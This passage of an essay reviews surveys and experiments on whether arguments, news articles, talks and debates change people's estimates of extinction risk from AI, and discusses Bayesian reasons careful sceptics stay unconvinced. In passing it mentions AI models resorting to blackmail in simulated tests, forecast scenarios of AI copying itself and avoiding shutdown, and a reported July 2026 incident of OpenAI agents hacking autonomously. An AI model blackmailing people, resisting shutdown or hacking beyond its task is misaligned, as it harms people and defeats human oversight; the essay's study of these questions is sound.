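Some of the change in people's answers was probably noise. Respondents who used a slider changed their answers more, in both directions, than those who typed a number or pressed a button, presumably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Those who chose between buttons also gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

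In the first round, by contrast, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Coin flips would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts attributes the drop to the counterarguments, because probabilities rose overall once it removed them. That is plausible, but the round had only about 40 people, and respondents were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments. Respondents also read the counterarguments last, with no replies to them. People who weigh what they read might well lower their probability after that, and they should if the counterarguments are good.

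Respondents rated the music text third most compelling of the eleven, yet it came third from last at raising their probabilities. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to rank arguments by asking the public. AI Impacts takes it as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. More charitably, respondents may have found the text a good argument that AI will change music and rated it accordingly. Either way, how compelling people find an argument is a poor measure of how much it persuades them. For example, one respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26% to zero.

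The arguments that raised probabilities most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competent agent with the wrong goals came next. Each text had around 45 readers, so the exact order could easily change if the study were repeated.

The argument from expert opinion came last, behind the music. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who warn about AI in public use that argument constantly. But the text gave 5% as an example of an expert's probability of extinction, and most respondents had started with a higher estimate. Someone who starts at 20%, reads that experts say 5% and drops to 10% has trusted the experts. To test whether respondents trusted the experts or ignored them, a researcher could show another group an expert estimate well above most people's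 starting point.

### "Has this reading changed your mind?"

Wilson got a much stronger result from a similar amount of reading. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk. The whole survey took them three minutes on average, and 79% said they were now more concerned about catastrophic risks, while 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Wilson concluded that public concern is "highly tractable".

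Much of the difference from AI Impacts probably comes from how Wilson asked the question. He didn't measure people's concern before they read the text. Instead, he asked them afterwards whether it had affected their concern, and offered three ways to say "more" and one way to say "less". People had to recall what they had thought three minutes earlier, and because the text's purpose was obvious, some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Twenty of the 100 were also Wilson's friends and family, who by his account had already put up with months of talk about AI risk.

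People can become more concerned without changing their probability estimate, so the 79% and AI Impacts' 20% don't contradict each other. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason to distrust any study in which people report their own change of mind.

Wilson also describes the impact on concern as moderate, based on a Cohen's f of 0.228. In his analysis, that statistic compares the four texts with one another. It would be zero if all four had raised concern equally, so it doesn't measure how much any of them raised it. The differences between the texts could be due to chance (p = 0.179). On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), the average was 1.88 for a story about gradually losing control of AI, 1.52 for a text on experts' views, 1.36 for an analogy about an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a company, and 1.24 for an explanation of literal goals and instrumental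 convergence.

Expert opinion ranked second of four here and last of eleven in the AI Impacts polls. Wilson's text also mentioned a 5% chance of catastrophe, but he didn't ask readers for a percentage, so they had no higher estimate of their own to lower. That fits the explanation that the 5% figure lowered answers in the AI Impacts polls, although both rankings are too imprecise to settle it.

### News stories and longer reading

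The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of extinction risks, has tested how real news articles and videos affect people's estimates of AI risk. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in December 2022 for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

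Participants also listed three events that could cause human extinction, before and after. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if AI appeared on the second list or moved up it, and between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the item. This test is very easy to pass, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction has an obvious answer ready, whether or not they believe it.

Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 points, with the biggest rise after a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For some items the average rose much more than the median, which suggests that a few people changed their answers a lot while the typical reader changed little.

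These rises are several times larger than the one AI Impacts found. A whole article or video may have a larger effect than a short argument, and the Observatory saw larger gains in awareness with longer articles, though with exceptions. But the Observatory had no control group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have risen after an article about something else. It also has no data on how long the effect lasted. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, a little over 3 of the 6.8 points would remain.

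More people have also heard of the risk since then. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 7% of Americans in its December 2022 survey named AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of extinction. That rose to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a later 2026 survey. The Observatory admits that the measure is rough and some participants don't take the questions seriously. Still, an article that introduced a new idea to most readers in 2022 would now reach many people who had already heard of it.

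A more recent experiment gave people much more to read. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained seven or eight pages from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and research by Anthropic in which AI models resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. The 97 people in the final sample had no computer science background and had passed a reading test on the texts.

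Hou and colleagues tested only whether the Doomsday readers changed. But they had also randomly assigned other people to read neutral texts about language models or recommendation systems, and those readers can serve as a rough control. The scores in the table are averages on five-point scales.

| View | Doomsday readers, before | After | Change | Change among readers of neutral texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
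| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| People may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The Doomsday readers became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, while the other readers became slightly more positive. In the last row, people seem to have become less worried about losing control after reading about catastrophe, probably because Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after. People first considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions, and later considered stronger ones, such as that people might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers.

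So the packet may well have made readers more worried about losing control, even though Hou and colleagues' own test of that question was inconclusive. The comparison is rough because they excluded 3 of the 100 Doomsday readers for failing the reading test, but up to 38 of the 200 in a neutral group, which could have made the groups less alike. They also never asked for a probability of extinction, and the packet could have worsened a reader's opinion of AI in general without making a catastrophe seem more likely.

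Campaigners more often test which message works best than whether any message works. Trippenbach and colleagues compared message themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" after a real incident replaced tech leaders' warnings in a focus-group script, but it doesn't give a sample size or mention a control group.

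For *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. showed 403 Americans 16 possible concerns about AI, including superintelligence, in October 2025. He randomly gave them either one-sentence definitions or longer descriptions with examples. Comparing the two groups can show what the extra detail adds, but not what hearing about the risks does, because everyone heard about all 16. How much people said they knew about AI had almost no relationship with how concerned they were (a correlation of −0.06), which also bears on whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism.

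### An evening at Harvard

The most striking figures for newcomers come from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions at the end.

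*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Average change |
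| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| All | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the topic before, whose estimate must also have risen for the figures to add up. The pattern may be real, and it is what one would expect if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. But the people with little familiarity were mostly not sceptics. The median estimate before the event was already in the 40–60% range, and Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and starting estimates. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing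 extinction risk from AI should be a global priority.

About 38 of the 89 started below 40%, and some of them may have been real sceptics. Kestin and Soares report that starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes sceptics will listen. But they don't give separate results for people who started very low. The lowest answer option was "under 5%", so a person who went from 0.1% to 4% would have counted as unchanged.

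The study also had no control group, and both authors were on stage. An audience that has just spent an hour with a speaker may want to be agreeable, even in an anonymous poll. Attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event, so those whose views had just changed might have underestimated how much they had known. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would overstate the talk's effect.

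Kestin and Soares support their findings with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the people with little familiarity they report 512 to 1, which sounds overwhelming. Nine of the 15 changed their answer and all nine went up. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be:

(1/2)⁹ = 1/512

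The ratio compares random movement with a model in which everyone who moves goes up. It gives good reason to think that the nine people did not move at random. But a convincing argument and a wish to please the speaker would both move people up. If the two explanations predict nine upward moves equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 to 1, so the result favours neither.

Only ten experts took part, too few to support much of a conclusion. Two gave lower answers after hearing the argument and none gave higher ones. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some of the objections more persuasive than other people did, such as the claim that models trained on human writing might be easier to align. The two could also have changed their answers for other reasons.

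### Votes at a debate

A debate should be a fairer test than a talk because both sides get the same chance to persuade. In June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Max Tegmark, a physicist, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and 92% said beforehand that they were open to changing their minds.

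Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a win for the sceptics, with a swing of 3 points against the motion, although the totals given at the end of the video (67% in favour before and 61% after) make it 6. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. It is unclear how many people replied. If people on one side were a little keener to reply, that alone could produce a swing of this size.

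A notice from Munk Debates (2023) states that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from the 3-point swing. The swing would be the same if 15% of the audience had moved against the motion and 12% towards it, and 27% would have changed sides. Vote totals show which side gained, but organisers need to match each person's two votes to find out how many people changed their minds.

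Two-thirds of the audience also agreed with the motion before the debate began. Because supporters outnumbered opponents, support would have fallen even if everyone had been equally likely to switch sides.

### What a trustworthy test would need

A trustworthy test would start with a control group. Half the participants would read the argument about catastrophic AI risk and half a text of the same length on another subject, and everyone would answer the same questions before and after. If the first group rose by 7 points and the second by 3, the argument would account for about 4 of the 7 points. This comparison removes the effect of answering twice but not the demand effect, because people who read the argument can still guess what the researcher wants. Researchers can make guessing harder by mixing the question in with others and asking it again in a survey that looks unrelated.

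The test would also need enough people who start out unconcerned, and researchers would have to report their results separately. A control group matters even more for these people, because their average answer will rise even if the argument has no effect. Someone who usually thinks the chance is about 10% might happen to answer 2% the first time, and they will probably answer higher the second time whatever they read in between. A group chosen for its low first answers will include many people like this, so its average will drift up, an effect called regression to the mean. The noise in the AI Impacts answers suggests that the drift could be considerable.

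A follow-up a few weeks later would show whether the change lasted, but it would need a control group. Otherwise, the researcher might credit the text with what people had since learned from the news. Awareness can rise without any experiment, as the Observatory's figure did by 10 points between its last two surveys.

Finally, researchers need to observe what people do. They could let participants give part of their payment to a charity of their choice, or offer a longer article from either side and record who opens it. Inaction would be only weak evidence of disbelief, since people ignore many risks they believe in.

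The table shows how the studies compare on these points.

| Study | Asked before and after | Control group | Separate results for unconcerned people | Later follow-up | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | Yes | Yes, the music text | No | No | No |
| Wilson | No, only after | No | No | No | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, both media tests | Yes | No | No | No | Voting intention only, in 2023 |
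| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday readers | Yes, partly with different questions | Neutral texts, but no direct test against them | No | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Munk Debates | Yes, totals only | No | No | No | No |

Field's reading experiment had a control text and Gates's team followed up months later, but both studied specialists, so their results are little evidence of how a newcomer would respond.

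A good test would be manageable in size unless the effect is very small. Suppose, as a guess, that people's changes in probability have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points, a researcher would need about 140 unconcerned people in each group. If one adult in four is unconcerned, as in Quinnipiac's poll, that means screening about 1,100 people, plus extra to cover dropouts before the follow-up. To detect an effect of 1.3 points, the average rise in the AI Impacts polls, the researcher would need about 2,100 in each group and would have to screen nearly 17,000.

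## Why do some careful sceptics stay unconvinced?

Two people can hear the same argument, give it the same weight and still disagree widely afterwards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows how. The rule is simplest when written with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

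new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an argument for catastrophic AI risk has a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning that people would be five times as likely to hear an argument this good if the risk were real as if it were not. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is real would go from odds of 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36%. Someone who starts at 0.1% would go from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%.

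Both listeners multiplied their odds by five. But a survey that measures change in percentage points would show the first rising by 26 points and the second by less than half a point, which would make it seem that the second had barely responded to the argument. The second listener would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50%. Five independent arguments, each with a ratio of 5, would be more than enough (5⁵ = 3,125). But arguments for AI risk often share premises, and a listener who multiplied all their ratios together would count the shared premises several times.

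More discussion won't necessarily close the gap either. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they have identical priors and if their final estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is a particular problem when people apply this theorem to real disputes. Much of the dispute over AI is about the priors themselves.

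### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

A ratio of 5 may be too generous. Advocates spend years polishing their arguments, and people pass on the versions that grip them, so a newcomer might well hear a convincing case for something false. Suppose the newcomer would hear a convincing case with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.6 if it were not:

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

A prior of 1% then rises only to about 1.5%. The table shows what different ratios do to different priors.

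| Prior | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 34% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% | 85% |

The 0.9 and 0.6 are invented, but they show why a person can call an argument compelling and barely change their mind without contradicting themselves. How much the argument should sway them depends mostly on how often false claims come with arguments this good.

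The ratio of 1.5 covers only hearing a convincing case. A listener who then checks one of its premises gets new evidence. If the premise would pass the check 80% of the time when the risk is real and 20% of the time when it is not, passing has a ratio of 4. Multiplying this by the original 1.5 gives 6, which raises a prior of 1% to nearly 6%. An argument that people can check may therefore deserve much more weight than one they cannot.

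### Epistemic learned helplessness

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019; first published in 2013) defends people who refuse to let a good argument change their minds. As a young man, Scott Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology say.

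Scott Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for declining to believe a conclusion just because the argument for it sounds convincing. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true (the likelihood ratio is 1), and the listener should keep their prior. Alexander thinks this is the right policy for most people most of the time, because otherwise any clever salesman or extremist could talk them into anything. A newcomer who says "that all makes sense, and I still don't believe it" may be following this policy.

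Alexander admits that the policy has costs. It protects whatever a person already believes, even in circles where "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or follow cranks, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. He limits his own distrust to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

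AI risk is also a harder case than Velikovsky, because Alexander could rely on archaeologists who agreed, while AI researchers are divided. A ratio of 1 leaves people's prior unchanged, which is different from treating the claim as impossible. Alexander says he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that an argument of this kind is right, but his reasoning doesn't support going that far. A newcomer can still use his test by reading a good case for AI risk and a good case against it. If each seems unanswerable until they read the next, they have good reason to distrust their own judgement on the subject.

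### Extraordinary claims and ordinary precautions

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is an informal statement of Bayes' rule. An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, so it becomes probable only if the evidence is far more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. This is hard to apply because we must first decide which claim is extraordinary.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised a debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so its rapid extinction looked extraordinary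 to them. The concerned forecasters started from the history of other species. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, so these forecasters thought it extraordinary to claim that people would live on safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

Both comparisons have some merit, but neither fits well. Humanity's long survival is little evidence about a danger that has never existed before. And people design AI systems, test them before release and train them to be helpful, whereas mammoths did none of this with the humans who hunted them. A person's prior depends heavily on which comparison they find more natural, and the slogan gives no reason to prefer either.

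Another reply is that people can take a danger seriously without believing in it. *Big bang, low bar* argues that when the possible harm is catastrophic, the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low. It criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing the concerns of leading AI scientists as fearmongering, since *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to rule the danger out with the certainty required. This is a good argument for investigating the risk, but it gives a sceptic no reason to raise their estimate. Someone can support a research programme and still put the risk at 0.1%.

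### Pascal's mugging

The low bar also makes some sceptics suspicious. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. But a trillionth of a quadrillion is a thousand expected deaths, so handing over your wallet seems worthwhile. If you lower the probability, he can name a bigger number.

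The argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else is a form of Pascal's mugging, a term that comes from Yudkowsky, himself an AI pessimist. A sceptic who hears it may feel mugged, and can reasonably refuse it even without being able to say what is wrong with the calculation. Alexander had never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but had never met anyone who lived by it either.

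*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* suggests that before such a calculation sways people, they should have a lower limit on the probability that they can be confident in, have an upper limit on the harm, and have searched for other possibilities where probability times harm is as large or larger. The mugger's threat meets none of these conditions. Its probability could be anything above zero, the harm has no upper limit, and some other stranger might be about to punish you for giving in.

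Catastrophic AI risk does better on the first two, at least at the probabilities most people in the debate give. The median sceptic in the institute's debate ended at 0.12%, or about one in 830. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of nearly ten million lives, without counting future generations or relying on any astronomical number. People often insure against misfortunes that are no more likely. One sceptic considered a 1% risk high, and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

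But sceptics are sometimes right to suspect a Pascal's mugging, in which someone uses huge stakes to justify acting on a tiny probability. One sceptic in the debate started with an estimate of one in a billion, and to someone with that estimate, an appeal to the stakes does look like a mugging. The suspicion is also fair when a speaker loses an argument about probability and falls back on "but what if there's even a tiny chance?" A speaker who thinks the chance is 5% should defend that estimate.

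### Do the steps multiply?

Many sceptics say that a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong, and that all of them are unlikely to happen together. Three of the eleven sceptics in the institute's debate named this as their main disagreement. This argument is a good defence against detailed stories, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen.

But the method is easy to misuse. If someone splits each of five 50% steps in two and gives each of the ten pieces 50%, the answer falls from about 3% to about 0.1%, although nothing about the world has changed. Each piece would need about 71% to keep the original answer, and few people adjust their numbers that way.

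The charge that multiplying understates risk is strongest when the steps share a cause. Take an extreme, invented case in which everything depends on whether people can control machines cleverer than themselves, and the chance that they can't is 50%. If they can't, each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening. If they can, each has a 10% chance. Anyone who considers one step alone will say 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the true figure is almost ten times higher:

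0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Someone who remembers the "given" in each factor will reach 30% by multiplying too.

A very small product of probabilities is also sensitive to mistakes in the list of steps. Suppose a sceptic calculates a risk of 0.1%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the list is badly wrong and that the risk in that case is 10%. Their overall estimate should be about 0.6%, and most of that comes from the possibility of a mistake.

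Concerned forecasters also applied the argument in reverse. One of them, under the alias Teshi, said that sceptics assume success unless several things go wrong, and that people like Teshi assume failure unless several go right. If survival needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 33%.

Multiplying probabilities can't show whether it is better to list the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival, but it can expose a mistake. A person who gets 3% for catastrophe from one list and 33% for survival from the other has left 64% unaccounted for, so at least one list is wrong. It may include a condition that isn't necessary or leave out another route to the same result. Looking for that error is more useful than arguing over whether to multiply.

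### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice put sceptical and concerned people together to see whether their views would converge. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, included specialists in AI and other dangers as well as superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

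The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the short term.

Critics thought the arguments hadn't been tested fairly. Alexander suggested that some participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before and had to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. One participant didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion declined over the months.

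### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's second project, in April and May 2023, tried to answer those criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The eleven participants who were concerned about AI risk were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Many came through Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the project.

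The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most also questioned AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

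They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The rise in the sceptics' median is equivalent to an update with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. This may overstate the arguments' effect, because the sceptics' average fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed their change to the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI since GPT-4 came out.

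The groups seemed to understand each other. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents said themselves. The report calls this moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, and later calls it strong. "Moderate" fits better, because there were only 22 participants and some complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

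These sceptics had already been through a months-long tournament before the 80 hours began, and most had exceptional forecasting records. The institute also selected people whose estimates were still below 1% after the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Newcomers might change their minds more than this group did. But the project does show that informed, hard-working people can understand the case for AI risk and still think disaster very unlikely this century.

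### What the sceptics already accepted

When the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* called existential catastrophe "very unlikely", they were judging a narrow outcome. Humanity had to die out, or its population or economy had to collapse almost completely for at least a million years. Permanent loss of human control didn't count if most people survived it. One reader of the report found the focus on extinction misleading, and thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

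The two groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered more outcomes and a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, against 32% for the median concerned participant. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, against 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the sceptics' long-term worry as one of the more thought-provoking results.

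The two groups also barely disagreed about step 1 of the argument. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A speech about how capable AI will become would do little to persuade many of these sceptics, who expected people to have centuries to respond and doubted that AI would develop goals that required killing everyone.

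### What would change their minds?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour each on four. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened. The table gives the medians for six of them.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if it happens |
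| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
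| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The best crux for bringing the groups together was the first event, in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concludes that leading models can do all three things outside the laboratory. This finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold. But both groups thought it would probably not happen, and most of the expected agreement comes from concerned people becoming less worried if years pass without it.

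Even so, it wouldn't bring them very close. In one typical pair, a sceptic started at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would leave them about 30 points apart, and a "no" about 19. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each answer was, the expected gap is between 21 and 22 points, barely less than before.

The items in the last two rows would make a large difference to the concerned group and none to the median sceptic. Each side would change its view most if people whose judgement it already trusted changed theirs, probably because this would suggest to it that new evidence had turned up. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group gave more weight to theory. A better theoretical argument may therefore be the kind of evidence that a sceptic trusts least.

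These conditional forecasts are shaky. Nobody has shown that people predict their own changes of mind well, and several concerned participants said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, then lowered them because of new attention from policymakers. The answers could also be unstable. On the warning-events question, the concerned group's median estimate if the events happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent an hour, which is lower than their starting point.

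### How have their forecasts fared?

The forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2035, and experts expected 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found both groups far too cautious about near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. That figure needs checking against the follow-up, since the guide gets the tournament's date wrong.

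This record is a good reason to doubt the sceptics' long timelines, including the 2450 date. It is a weaker reason to doubt their estimates of catastrophe, because the experts also expected slower progress, and because fast progress wasn't what the sceptics said would change their minds. For example, they thought it 70% likely that AI would pass a coding milestone by 2030, and their median risk estimate was 0.12% whether it did or not. Concerned people can fairly reply that if progress keeps coming sooner than forecast, society will have less time to respond than the sceptics expect.

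Most of the cruxes run until 2030, so they can't be answered "no" yet, but they could be answered "yes" at any time. The question about METR still appears to be open. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents doesn't settle it, because a "yes" would require testers to conclude that the agents could copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown.

That incident comes closer to settling the fourth event in the table. Autonomous hacking by an AI is on that question's list of power-seeking behaviour, and OpenAI did contain the agents. A strict judge could still object that the attack began in a hacking test, or that stopping some agents is different from trying to disable the whole system. By the sceptics' own forecasts, their median estimate would be 0.20% after a clear "yes" and 0.12% after a "no".

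## Does it help to say that experts are worried?

The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate spent 80 hours on AI risk. Almost no newcomer will do that, so people who want to warn the public often leave out the reasoning and say who is worried. Most tests of consensus messages, which report how many experts hold a view, have been about climate change, and the findings may not carry over to AI.

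### The gateway belief model

Most people can't check climate science for themselves, so they rely partly on what they think scientists believe, and many underestimate how far scientists agree. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) calls this estimate of agreement a "gateway belief" because changing it leads to other changes. Under this model, people who hear that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that people are changing the climate should first revise their estimate of the agreement, then their own belief and how much they worry, and finally their support for action.

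In one experiment, most of the 1,104 American participants read some version of the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%. On scales from 0 to 100, belief that climate change is happening rose by 3.9 points and support for public action by 1.7.

The message itself probably contributed less than that. By the model's own coefficients, it raised the estimate of agreement by 12.8 points compared with a control group, and each of those points added 0.12 points of belief:

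12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5

Following every path in the model as far as support for public action gives a rise of about half a point out of 100.

Dan Kahan, a specialist in science communication, reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*. He objected that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. This objection is serious because the control group shows what the message adds. But the study was too small to settle the matter. If the control group was about as large as each message group, it had roughly 100 people, and the standard error of the comparison would be about 2 points, larger than the 1.5-point effect.

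Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, point out that later experiments rarely found a significant difference in attitudes or policy support either. One of their examples is *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans that found no significant direct paths from the message to people's attitudes. This example supports their point less than it seems to, because a direct path is the effect left after accounting for the change in perceived agreement, and no effect should be left if the gateway model is right.

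### How large is the effect?

Larger datasets give a clearer answer. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared the 97% message with a control message among 10,527 people. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

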